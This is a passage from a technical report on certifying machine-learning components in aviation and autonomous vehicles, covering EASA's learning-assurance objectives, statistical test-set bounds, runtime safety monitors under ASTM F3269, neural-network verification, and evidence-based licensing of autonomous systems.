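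EASA also wants evidence that the training process is stable. Developers can retrain the network with some examples replaced, with errors added to the labels or with different random starting weights. If the results vary widely, the delivered network's good performance may be partly due to luck. Developers can test only a sample of the possible variations, so they have to justify how much retraining they consider enough.

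Testers first measure the trained network's error rate on the test set. They then check it against each requirement and test it with small disturbances such as sensor noise, difficult conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the operating domain, and "adversarial" inputs designed to make it fail. Mathematical proof can help, for example by showing that no small change to a particular image would alter the network's answer. EASA notes that such proofs currently cover only small regions around individual inputs, so they cannot establish how the network behaves on inputs between those regions.

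If the results are poor, developers may collect more data or change the training. They may then need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

Next, engineers freeze the network and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. They remove the parts used only in training, change the file format and perhaps simplify the arithmetic. EASA separates conversions that preserve the network's behaviour within a stated tolerance from changes that may affect it, such as deleting weights or storing them with fewer digits. Engineers verify the trained network again after changes that affect its behaviour. After installation, they repeat the test and explain any differences. Current hardware guidance covers several kinds of chip but not graphics processors, whose parallel operations can interfere with one another in complicated ways.

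Monitoring continues in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. The network is not allowed to learn in operation, so developers retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. Monitoring can reveal drift, such as a gradual loss of accuracy as airports install new lighting, but only if engineers can later find out what the right answer was. They can do this easily for the runway finder by comparing its output with the aircraft's recorded position, but many other components have no such reference.

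Each step leaves some doubt, which EASA's process does not combine into a single figure. Measured error rates go to the engineers responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment, who must show that the aircraft can tolerate them. Where developers cannot understand a network well enough to meet every objective, EASA expects separate measures to deal with the residual risk. The applicant proposes the balance between meeting objectives and adding such measures, and the authority accepts the remaining risk when it approves the design.

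EASA also limits the risk it might be accepting. Under the 2024 concept paper, it will initially reject learned components at development assurance Levels A and B, where errors could contribute to catastrophic or hazardous failures. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, at no higher than Level D.

### What a test on 100,000 images can show

One of EASA's objectives is a generalisation bound, a limit on how far a network's error rate in service could exceed the rate measured during development. Developers would ideally calculate it from the training data. The concept paper gives a classic formula:

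gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training samples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex a pattern this type of network can fit. If d is one million, which is modest for a vision network, the bound with 100 million training images allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points. Reducing this limit to 0.6 points would take about 390 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large, separate test set. The resulting bound does not depend on the network's complexity.

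Hoeffding's inequality provides one. For n independent test samples:

P(true error − observed error ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

For 99.9% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.001. With 100,000 samples:

ε = √(ln 1,000 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0059

The true error rate therefore exceeds the observed rate by at most about 0.6 percentage points. If the network misplaces the runway in 1,000 of the 100,000 images, its observed error rate is 1%, and developers can be 99.9% confident that its true rate is below 1.6%.

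| Independent test samples | Margin above the observed error rate | Highest plausible error rate if the test finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 points | 1 in 145 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 1 in 1,450 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 1 in 14,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 1 in 145,000 |

All the figures assume 99.9% confidence. The last column comes from an exact calculation for a test without errors, which gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality.

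This helps engineers design the rest of the system, because they know how many wrong answers to plan for, but it is far from meeting an aviation failure target. If the camera takes one image a second, an error rate of 1.6% means about 58 wrong answers an hour, while even a major failure condition should occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. A wrong answer need not cause a failure, since the system can compare successive images and check them against other instruments. But successive images often share the same glare or haze, so their errors are not independent, just as redundant computers that share a power supply can fail together.

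The test images also need to be independent of one another. Suppose the 100,000 images came from 500 approaches, 200 from each. If the network tends to get all the images from one approach right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more information than 500 independent images would, and the margin grows to about 8 points. Keeping the test images out of the training set, as EASA requires, does not solve this problem.

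Reusing the test set also weakens the result. If developers test 20 finished networks on the same images and choose the best, the margin rises only slightly, to 0.7 points, as long as they account for all 20 when calculating it. If they instead study the errors and retrain the network to remove them, the simple formula no longer applies.

The most serious problem arises when test samples do not come from real operating conditions. Suppose that 5% of the images in service are hazy, that the test set contains no haze, and that the network errs on 1% of clear images and 30% of hazy ones:

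0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

The true error rate is well above the supposed limit of 1.6%, and testing on a million more clear images would not reveal this. In general, developers have to add to the test's limit the share of operations that the test failed to represent, because the network might fail in all of them. Estimating that share requires knowledge of real operations, which the test set cannot supply. The overall rate also does not show that errors cluster on hazy days, when the pilot would have a system that is wrong almost a third of the time.

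### A fragment of an assurance case

An assurance case connects such results to a claim about a particular use. A fragment for the runway finder could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Within its operating domain, the component misplaces the runway in fewer than 2% of images | The four claims below | Whether those claims are sufficient |
| The operating domain matches the approaches that the aircraft will fly | Review by pilots and camera engineers, and a year of flight records | Conditions that did not occur that year |
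| The test images are independent and realistic | One image from each of 100,000 approaches, none of them used in training, with light, weather and airports in the same proportions as in the flight records | Features of the scenes that nobody measured |
| The frozen network errs on fewer than 1.6% of such images | 1,000 errors in 100,000 images, and Hoeffding's inequality | A chance of at most 1 in 1,000 that the sample was misleading |
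| The aircraft's computer gives the same answers | A repeat of the test on the installed hardware, within a stated tolerance | Hardware effects that the test did not trigger |

The 1.6% from the test is 0.4 points below the 2% in the main claim, so the claim would hold even if the network failed on every image from conditions that the test missed, as long as those conditions made up no more than about 0.4% of images. A reviewer can then ask whether the flight records justify that figure. The evidence takes a long time to collect. A fleet making 300 landings a day would need 11 months to gather one image from each of 100,000 approaches.

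Standards and methods from outside aviation treat the doubt in the right-hand column differently. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, as when a working camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Developers test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't. They compare the estimated residual risk with a criterion set in advance, and the manufacturer decides whether the vehicle is ready for release. After release, the manufacturer has to watch for scenarios that the search missed.

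UL 4600, a United States standard for autonomous products, requires a full safety case and lists many topics the case must address. The developer sets the acceptable level of risk, and an independent assessor examines the argument. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that could show a claim to be false. Engineers could compare the runway finder's output with the aircraft's recorded position after every landing. A sustained error rate of 3% within the operating domain would refute the 2% claim, even if the original test supported it.

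York's AMLAS covers a single learned component. It keeps some verification data away from the developers and has engineers log the component's known errors so that the surrounding system can tolerate them. SACE, York's companion method, covers the whole autonomous system and includes a stage on what happens outside the operating domain, for instance when fog arrives halfway through an approach. Both methods produce an argument for others to judge but don't set an acceptable level of risk.

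EASA's list of objectives is easier for an authority to check than a free-form argument, and it makes applicants easier to compare. But an applicant can satisfy each objective without explaining why meeting them all makes the system acceptable. An assurance case requires that explanation, though a persuasive explanation may still be wrong.

### The state of the rules

These requirements are not yet binding in Europe. EASA is developing the rules under task RMT.0742, which responds to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. On 10 November 2025 it published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under oversight (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*,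 2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

Manufacturers do not have to wait for this process to finish. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

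In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. This draft, which introduced the Level 3 guidance, also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Reinforcement learning does not fit neatly into the process described above, because the software's own actions determine which situations it encounters, and a fixed collection of labelled examples cannot represent them all.

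mefby's blog summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) says the draft aims to bound and manage uncertainty, since nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. It also reports a proposal to lower a component's required assurance level by one step if the component makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This would be a significant change from the 2024 paper, which allowed no reductions for items within learned components. The case for accepting weaker evidence about a component would then rest partly on an estimate of its safety benefit.

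The industry standard is running late. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it as a single document, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on how reinforcement learning would fit is due in June 2027.

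The 2025 draft covers only networks trained offline on labelled data, and it leaves out human factors and information security. For aircraft, its limit is Level C, the same as EASA's. For ground-based air traffic systems, it allows one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit, so a developer could follow the standard in full and still have a system that EASA considers too critical to accept.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles rather than detailed objectives. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service and would need different methods. The FAA intends to work within the existing certification system, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. The delay to ARP6983 may therefore matter more in the United States than in Europe, where EASA has published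 its own detailed objectives.

### Good process and good product

A common objection is that a developer could meet every objective and still deliver a poor network. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA states what developers must achieve, but that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for achieving it. Two companies could therefore claim to meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

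Supporters can answer that DO-178C does not link its objectives to a failure rate either, yet authorities accept it because software developed this way has a good record. The comparison is limited because that record comes from programs that reviewers could read and correct line by line. For a neural network, most of the protection has to come from data and tests.

Rushby found that failures of aircraft software came from faulty requirements. Learned components carry a similar risk, because their operating domain, labels and data now largely take the place of detailed requirements, and a careful process can miss a mistake in any of them.

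The stronger reply is that learning assurance does examine the product. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with thresholds for acceptable error, and EASA requires a test of the finished network on the hardware that will fly. A network that performs badly in representative conditions will fail, even if its development was well documented. This answers the objection for error rates that a test set can measure, but not for much rarer failures. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the certification objectives.

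For now, the case therefore depends heavily on the restriction to Level C. If the runway finder can contribute to a major failure at worst, the aircraft should survive its errors, and a measured error rate is relevant evidence that the rest of the system can handle them. EASA plans to revisit its restrictions as experience accumulates. Service at Level C would show whether developers' predicted error rates hold on real approaches, but supporting the Level B limit of one failure in ten million hours would take far more flying.

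## The case for keeping unpredictable components under a verified monitor

How often a learned component fails matters less if its failures cannot cause an accident. Some engineers therefore want certification to rest on the parts of a system that they can check. In the strict form of this view, designers keep unpredictable components out of critical functions. In the permissive form, such a component may control the aircraft or vehicle as long as a simpler, verified monitor watches it and can hand control to a safe fallback.

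### Leaving unpredictable components out

NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), usually called STANAG 4671, adapts the design rules for light piloted aeroplanes to unmanned military aircraft. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, lists "non-deterministic flight" among the subjects the standard does not cover. This means flight where nobody has set the profile in advance or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. The scope text in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec also excludes avoiding other aircraft, licensing crews and approving operating organisations.

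Despite the exclusion, an authority can still write its own requirements for such an aircraft, but the standard does not help the manufacturer meet them. The definition depends on what the crew can predict, not on the technology. A learned component that adjusts the engine on a planned route might therefore be within scope, while a conventional program that replans the route in ways the crew cannot predict might be excluded.

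Civil manufacturers can get close to the strict form by building on automation that authorities already know. Wisk, a Boeing company, is developing an electric air taxi that will fly predefined routes without a pilot on board, overseen by people on the ground. In FLYING Magazine's *Breaking New Ground* (2026), Wisk's head of certification, Cindy Comer, prefers "automated" to "autonomy" and notes that the Boeing 737 and Airbus A350 also have automated systems. Wisk keeps flight control, mission management and contingency management in separate systems, so engineers can test a change to one system and its interfaces without retesting all the aircraft's software. Comer did not say whether any of these systems contains a learned component.

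The strict form lets authorities keep their existing methods, and it suits tasks such as following a route. It is much less useful for tasks that nobody knows how to program well by conventional means, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Designers then have to give up the task, leave it to a person or find a different sensor that makes the task simpler.

### How a monitored system works

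The permissive form does not require engineers to find every flaw in the unpredictable component. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it ensures that this does not affect safety.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version of this approach, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that engineers could replace the control software of a running system without endangering it. Simplex pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A decision module leaves the complex controller in charge only while the system is in a state from which the simple controller could still recover. The module therefore doesn't have to judge whether the complex controller has made a mistake,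 which may be impossible at the time.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns this idea into a set of parts and requirements for unmanned aircraft. Its main example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The United States Air Force has installed a version of this system on its F-16 fighters.

| Part | What it does | In ground-collision avoidance |
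|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task, without having met aviation's usual development standards | The pilot |
| Input manager | Rejects invalid data and checks that measurements are consistent with one another | Checks the aircraft's position, speed and height |
| Safety monitor | Compares the system's behaviour with a threshold and chooses who or what should be in control | Predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground |
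| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects the pilot or the autopilot |
| Recovery function | Produces commands that keep the system safe | Flies a manoeuvre away from the ground |

The pilot counts as the unverified component because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is flying clear of the terrain.

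F3269 uses two limits. The outer limit is the boundary of safe behaviour, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit is the threshold at which the monitor switches to the recovery function. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the sensors to measure, the monitor to detect the problem, the switch to operate and the recovery to take effect before the system crosses the outer limit. After a switch, the system may return to normal and give control back to the complex function, remain safely under the recovery function, or fail by crossing the outer limit.

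Designers also have to work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which a recovery function can deal with it. The system is protected only where the two overlap, and F3269 forbids relying on that protection anywhere else.

The more severe a failure of the complex function would be, the more rigorously engineers must develop the other parts. If an error could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and fallback need assurance to match, but they can be conventional software of the kind DO-178C already covers. Developers may therefore be able to use learned components in functions that EASA, in its 2024 paper, considers too critical for them. Improving the complex function after certification also takes less work, because the safety argument does not depend on the function's internal workings. However, F3269 warns designers not to use a monitor to make up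 for a badly designed component.

### A monitor that stops a vehicle

Consider a driverless delivery vehicle whose route and speed come from a learned planner. A separate monitor measures the distance to any stationary obstacle ahead, and the fallback is to brake in a straight line. The vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the obstacle crosses the threshold, and they slow the vehicle by 5 m/s². If its speed stays constant during the delay, it needs:

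15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

If the sensor can overestimate the distance by up to 3 metres, the monitor must act when the measured distance falls to 33 metres. Acting at a measured 30 metres would be too late, because the obstacle might be only 27 metres away.

The threshold falls as the vehicle slows. At 10 m/s, for instance, it is 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 metres. This matters because the monitor also runs during ordinary stops. Suppose the planner brakes gently, at 3 m/s², starting 42.5 metres from a queue of cars and aiming to stop 5 metres behind it. If the monitor has to allow for a longer delay or a larger sensing error, it will interrupt this safe stop.

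| Delay | Sensing error allowed for | Threshold at 15 m/s | Result during an ordinary stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m | 33 m | The planner completes the stop |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 35 m | Emergency braking at 7.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 40 m | Emergency braking at 13.2 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 3 m | 40.5 m | Emergency braking at 12.6 m/s |

These results assume that the sensor is accurate during the stop. Even in the first row, the vehicle comes within about 1.1 metres of the threshold, so a reading 2 metres too short at that point would trigger the emergency brakes.

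Needless stops can be dangerous too. Suppose the monitor, like the human supervisor in the earlier example, misses one dangerous error in 100, which leaves one accident per million hours. Suppose it also makes one needless stop every 1,000 hours, and another vehicle runs into the back of this one in 1 out of 1,000 such stops. That adds another accident per million hours, for a total of two. A more cautious monitor might miss only one error in 200 but stop needlessly ten times as often. The total would then rise to 10.5 accidents per million hours, about five times as many, even though this monitor catches more errors. Partly for this reason, F3269 recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification.

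### What formal proof can add

Engineers can prove that the monitor works in every situation their model describes, not just in the thousands that testers can try. For the delivery vehicle, they would first show that it starts with enough stopping distance. They would then show that if it has enough at one check and the monitor leaves the planner in control, it will still have enough at the next check, whatever the planner commands in the meantime. Finally, they would show that the fallback stops the vehicle before it reaches the obstacle. Because the proof allows for any command, it works for any planner, even one that nobody understands.

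The example's calculation does not hold for "whatever the planner commands", because it assumes a constant speed during the half-second delay and an unverified planner might accelerate. At 2 m/s², the vehicle would cover 7.75 metres during the delay and reach 16 m/s, then need another 25.6 metres to stop, for a total of 33.35 metres instead of 30. With a 3-metre sensing error, a monitor that acts at 33 metres would let the vehicle hit the obstacle at almost 6 m/s. Engineers could raise the threshold to 36.4 metres or prevent the planner from accelerating near an obstacle. Tests with a planner that did not accelerate near obstacles would probably not have revealed the problem.

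The proof still depends on its assumptions about the brakes, the delay, the sensor and the obstacle. Engineers have to support these with measurements.

### Proofs about the networks themselves

If engineers could prove enough about a learned component directly, it might not need a monitor. The classic example of direct proof involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design was a large table of recommended turns, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two aircraft's speeds, and chooses among five recommendations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the tool Reluplex and used it to prove, for example, that most of these networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found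 inputs for which some networks violated other requirements.

A typical tool calculates the range of values each unit in the network can produce. For example, if a unit outputs 2x − y − 1, or zero when that is negative, with x between 1 and 3 and y between 0 and 2, its output must lie between 0 and 5. The tool passes these ranges from layer to layer until it has limits on the final answer. If those limits are too loose to settle the question, it divides the input ranges into smaller ones and tries again. The number of divisions can grow extremely fast in large networks.

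Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. The 2026 problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) also list in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, small vision transformers with about 70,000, and one image classifier with 138 million. Organisers set these networks as problems, but tools do not necessarily prove every property of them within the time limit. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

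The properties being proved matter more than the sizes of the networks. Engineers can state a requirement for ACAS Xu over whole ranges of distance and speed because its inputs are physical quantities. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Most proofs about image classifiers therefore cover only small changes to individual images, the limitation that EASA pointed out.

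Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results, so in borderline cases the installed network may behave differently from the one in the proof. The tools can also be wrong, and the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer, compared with the 10 it awards for a correct one. In 2026 a tool called vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, came second out of 13. Powerful verification tools have evidently become much easier to write, but an authority would still need grounds for trusting their results.

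For now, direct proof suits small networks with meaningful inputs, such as one that chooses an evasive turn, so it complements monitoring well.

### Cheaper proofs of ordinary code

The monitor, switch and fallback are ordinary programs, which have recently become much easier to formally verify. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

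EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 small test programs that call the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which is more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Both projects verified compiled code, so their results do not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

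Language models' mistakes are less of a problem when they write proofs than in most other uses. A proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). An authority could therefore accept a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows applicants to use formal proof in place of some tests.

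Easier proof strengthens the case for monitors more than the case for learning assurance, because a monitor has short, definite requirements and a learned component often does not. It could also make more complicated monitors practical to verify. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the delivery vehicle needs a threshold of 48 metres. A simple monitor would have to use that threshold all the time, which would cause many needless stops. A more complicated one could estimate the road's grip and use 33 metres when the road is dry, but its developers would have more code to verify.

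The proofs about libraries do not show that the monitor calculates stopping distance correctly. A monitor that ignored the half-second delay would calculate 22.5 metres instead of 30, and it could do so forever without its software crashing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. For a monitor, this includes deciding what braking performance and maximum sensor error to assume, which is a job for vehicle engineers.

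### An argument for a monitored component

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote templates for assurance cases about autonomous systems for the United Kingdom's defence laboratory. Their monitor template includes claims that the learned sensor has certain properties, that guards detect when it may be leaving its safe region, and that recovery actions bring the system back. It also requires a justification that these are sufficient in combination. Most of the difficulty is in this justification, because each part could work as specified and the whole system could still fail.

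The template describes several kinds of guard. An environmental guard checks whether conditions resemble those in which the component works well. A light sensor, for example, can keep a drone from flying in the dark. A health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the component. It might alter an image slightly several times and flag a possible fault if the network's answer keeps changing. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against limits, as the stopping-distance monitor does. The system can recover by correcting its course, slowing down, pausing, or abandoning the mission.

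Bloomfield and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold, which they collected partly in workshops with outside experts. Several concern the quality of the guards, such as checks that take too long, while others cast doubt on the approach itself. The usual remedies for problems with the guards are simpler guards, more evidence or a more modest claim.

### When the monitor shares the faulty sensor

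Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner and monitor share a laser scanner, and the scanner fails to detect a dark trailer across the road. The planner continues at 15 m/s, and the monitor correctly calculates from the scanner's data that there is plenty of room. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the sensor is never wrong by more than 3 metres is false.

Designers can give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type. If the planner's camera misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the monitor's radar independently misses one in 1,000, both will miss one in 10 million. But some obstacles and weather conditions are difficult for both sensors. If the radar misses one in ten of the obstacles that the camera misses, both will miss one in 100,000, which is 100 times worse. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using different types of input and separate computers, then estimating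 the dependence that remains. Engineers need to measure how well the radar performs when the camera fails, but the camera's failures are rare and therefore hard to collect.

A deeper problem arises if the monitor needs a learned component to perceive the hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor they protect. This is easy when a simple measurement is enough. A ground-collision system can compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map, and a radar can detect that something is in the road without recognising what it is. Such simple monitors raise more false alarms, since one that cannot tell a child from a drifting plastic bag has to stop for both. If the safe response depends on what the object is, a simple monitor may not be possible.

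### When there is no safe fallback

Stopping is often a good fallback for a road vehicle, but not on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight. If the runway goes out of view at 100 metres, the aeroplane can usually climb away and try again. But if one engine has failed and little fuel is left, it may have to land using the component that the monitor has flagged as unreliable. Under F3269, this situation is outside the system's coverage, and the standard provides no assurance for it.

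One reply is that designers should keep the system from entering such situations. If fog lets the delivery vehicle's sensors confirm only 18 metres of clear road, the vehicle can stay safe by slowing to 10 m/s, the speed at which its threshold is 18 metres. It could also wait outside a railway crossing until there is room on the far side. Aviation already works this way in some respects. Airliners carry enough fuel to reach another airport, and flight tests establish the limits within which a helicopter may land.

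Designers can also provide several fallbacks, in which case F3269 requires the monitor to have a scheme for prioritizing them, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk. An air taxi might first try to continue on simpler controls, then divert to a nearby landing site, and as a last resort come down in an open field. Each option needs its own evidence, and the last may merely be less dangerous than carrying on. F3269 also allows a person to serve as the fallback, but this helps only if people can take over reliably at short notice.

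These replies make the approach workable for many tasks, but only by restricting what the system may do. They are weakest when the only safe option is to keep performing well, as in the final seconds of a landing without enough fuel to try again. In such cases, the component's reliability matters as much as it would without a monitor.

### When nobody specified the hazard

A monitor can respond only to quantities that somebody chose to measure and limits that somebody set, but it can still be useful in situations nobody foresaw. The stopping-distance monitor protects against a planner that heads for a wall because of strange lighting, corrupted data or a flaw no engineer has imagined, since all of these reduce the measured distance to the wall. Limits on physical outcomes can therefore cover an unlimited number of causes. This is an advantage over testing, which has to reproduce a cause to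 find it.

The approach fails when the specification omits the harm. The same monitor would let the vehicle drive into floodwater, because it would not detect the water as an obstacle, or block an ambulance while keeping a safe distance from everything. It would also fail if nobody had considered wet roads. If the brakes achieved only 3 m/s² and the threshold were still 33 metres, the vehicle could hit an obstacle at about 9.5 m/s. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a component can switch erratically between answers without crossing any limit, and that complex behaviour may have no clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

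Environmental guards can trigger a fallback when a situation merely looks unfamiliar. Developers can, for instance, train a network to report low confidence on inputs unlike its training data. They have to find a suitable confidence threshold by testing, and adjust it whenever the network changes, because the score is not a probability of being right. One study compared more than 50 confidence measures for a single task, judging depth from pairs of images. Such a guard may also miss a dangerous scene that looks ordinary, such as a flooded road that looks like a wet one.

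The other answer is to restrict the operating domain until few surprises remain. A shuttle on a fenced route with good drainage is unlikely to meet floodwater or an ambulance. But somebody still has to think of those hazards to know that the route needs a fence and drains.

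## The case for licensing the machine as human operators are licensed

Some engineers and policy researchers argue that a machine which takes over an operator's job should go through the same licensing process as the operator. Authorities let new pilots fly even though nobody can list every hazard they will meet. Pilots' own behaviour also varies, since two pilots may handle the same storm differently, and so may one pilot when tired. Authorities cope by examining a sample of each candidate's behaviour, requiring supervised practice and restricting what beginners may do.

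According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a tool is certified for use within set limits and under proper care, while a person in a responsible position has to show, sometimes repeatedly, the understanding and skills that the duties require. A self-driving car is both the vehicle and the driver, and it can be unclear which authority is responsible for approving the driver. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for cars and the states license drivers. According to Wisconsin DOT's public Q&A page, *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, it has not been determined who licenses the automation.

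Military aviation has a similar gap. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a dissertation on naval aircraft, describes clearing an aircraft as an engineering process and qualifying its pilot as "largely a trust process". A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. An authority would need evidence in place of that trust to license a machine for the same job.

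### Evidence-based licensure

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the United States government, developed such a scheme for the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) propose that an authority license a system for specified missions, environments and ways of operating it. They compare this to a driving licence, which covers cars but not buses and rests on evidence such as the applicant's age, training, road test and record. To grant a licence, the authority would need enough confidence in the system for its intended purpose, but not proof beyond doubt.

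They change the usual approach because testers of ordinary equipment need to show only that it will carry out commands faithfully. An autonomous system must also choose suitable actions for itself, quickly enough and in situations that testers never staged.

The evidence goes into dependability cases, which are assurance cases that can cover security, reliability and effectiveness as well as safety. Large claims depend on smaller ones. For example, the claim that a drone will not hit obstacles depends partly on a claim that it can detect buildings in flight. Developers can support them with formal proofs, test results, records of how they built the system, and its history in similar conditions. Much of this evidence is the same as for learning assurance or a monitored system, but under licensing the authority grants a limited permission early and revises it as evidence accumulates.

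To score a system's behaviour, testers need an independent standard of what it should have done. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle and divide it into an "answer key", a "grader" and a "score". For a drone, the answer key might require it to stay at least 10 metres from obstacles and hold its airspeed within 3% of the target. The grader would compare measurements from the test range with these limits, and the score would record how often and by how much the drone broke them. Engineers derive the oracle from what users need, not from the drone's design, so that it doesn't repeat the designers' mistakes.

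An oracle can judge the outcome of an action without identifying the best action in advance. For example, it is easy to see that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a route across that ground is difficult. Where nobody can write the standard as a program, human experts can score the machine, as flight examiners score pilots.

Developers sometimes build an oracle's check into the product as part of a run-time monitor. The check is then no longer independent, and testers need a new oracle to judge how well the monitor works. Tate and colleagues illustrate this with a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Its software checked for misaligned data packets and had a routine to handle them, but nobody had set a standard for the routine or monitored it in testing. The developers therefore did not know how often packets were misaligned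 or how long the system took to recover.

The licence remains provisional after the system enters service. If a monitor finds that the system's decisions increasingly differ from the standard, the authority can recall the unit. A system that learns in service has to repeat its tests periodically, after certain events, or both. The new licence may be wider or narrower, and if it is narrower, the operating organisation may be able to restore the original software. Changing the requirements during development is expensive, because engineers have to redesign the system and then rebuild the case for its licence.

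### From light wind to general operations

Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. During development, strong winds turn out to cause the most trouble. They push the drone off its path and make it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. The authority could therefore issue licences in this order:

| Stage | Wind | Ground |
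|---|---|---|
| Initial licence | Light | Flat |
| Extension for wind | Heavier | Flat |
| Extension for obstacles | Light | Trees, buildings and poles |
| General licence | Light or heavier | Any |

The two extensions can come in either order, but holding both does not qualify the drone for strong wind among obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone plans to pass obstacles 10 metres away. In light wind it strays by up to 2 metres and, because it misjudges its speed, turns up to 1 metre late. The total error of 3 metres leaves plenty of room. In strong wind it strays by up to 8 metres and turns up to 4 metres late, a total of 12 metres. That is harmless over flat ground, but among trees it could cause a collision. The drone would pass both extension tests and still be unsafe in the combined conditions, so the general licence needs its own evidence.

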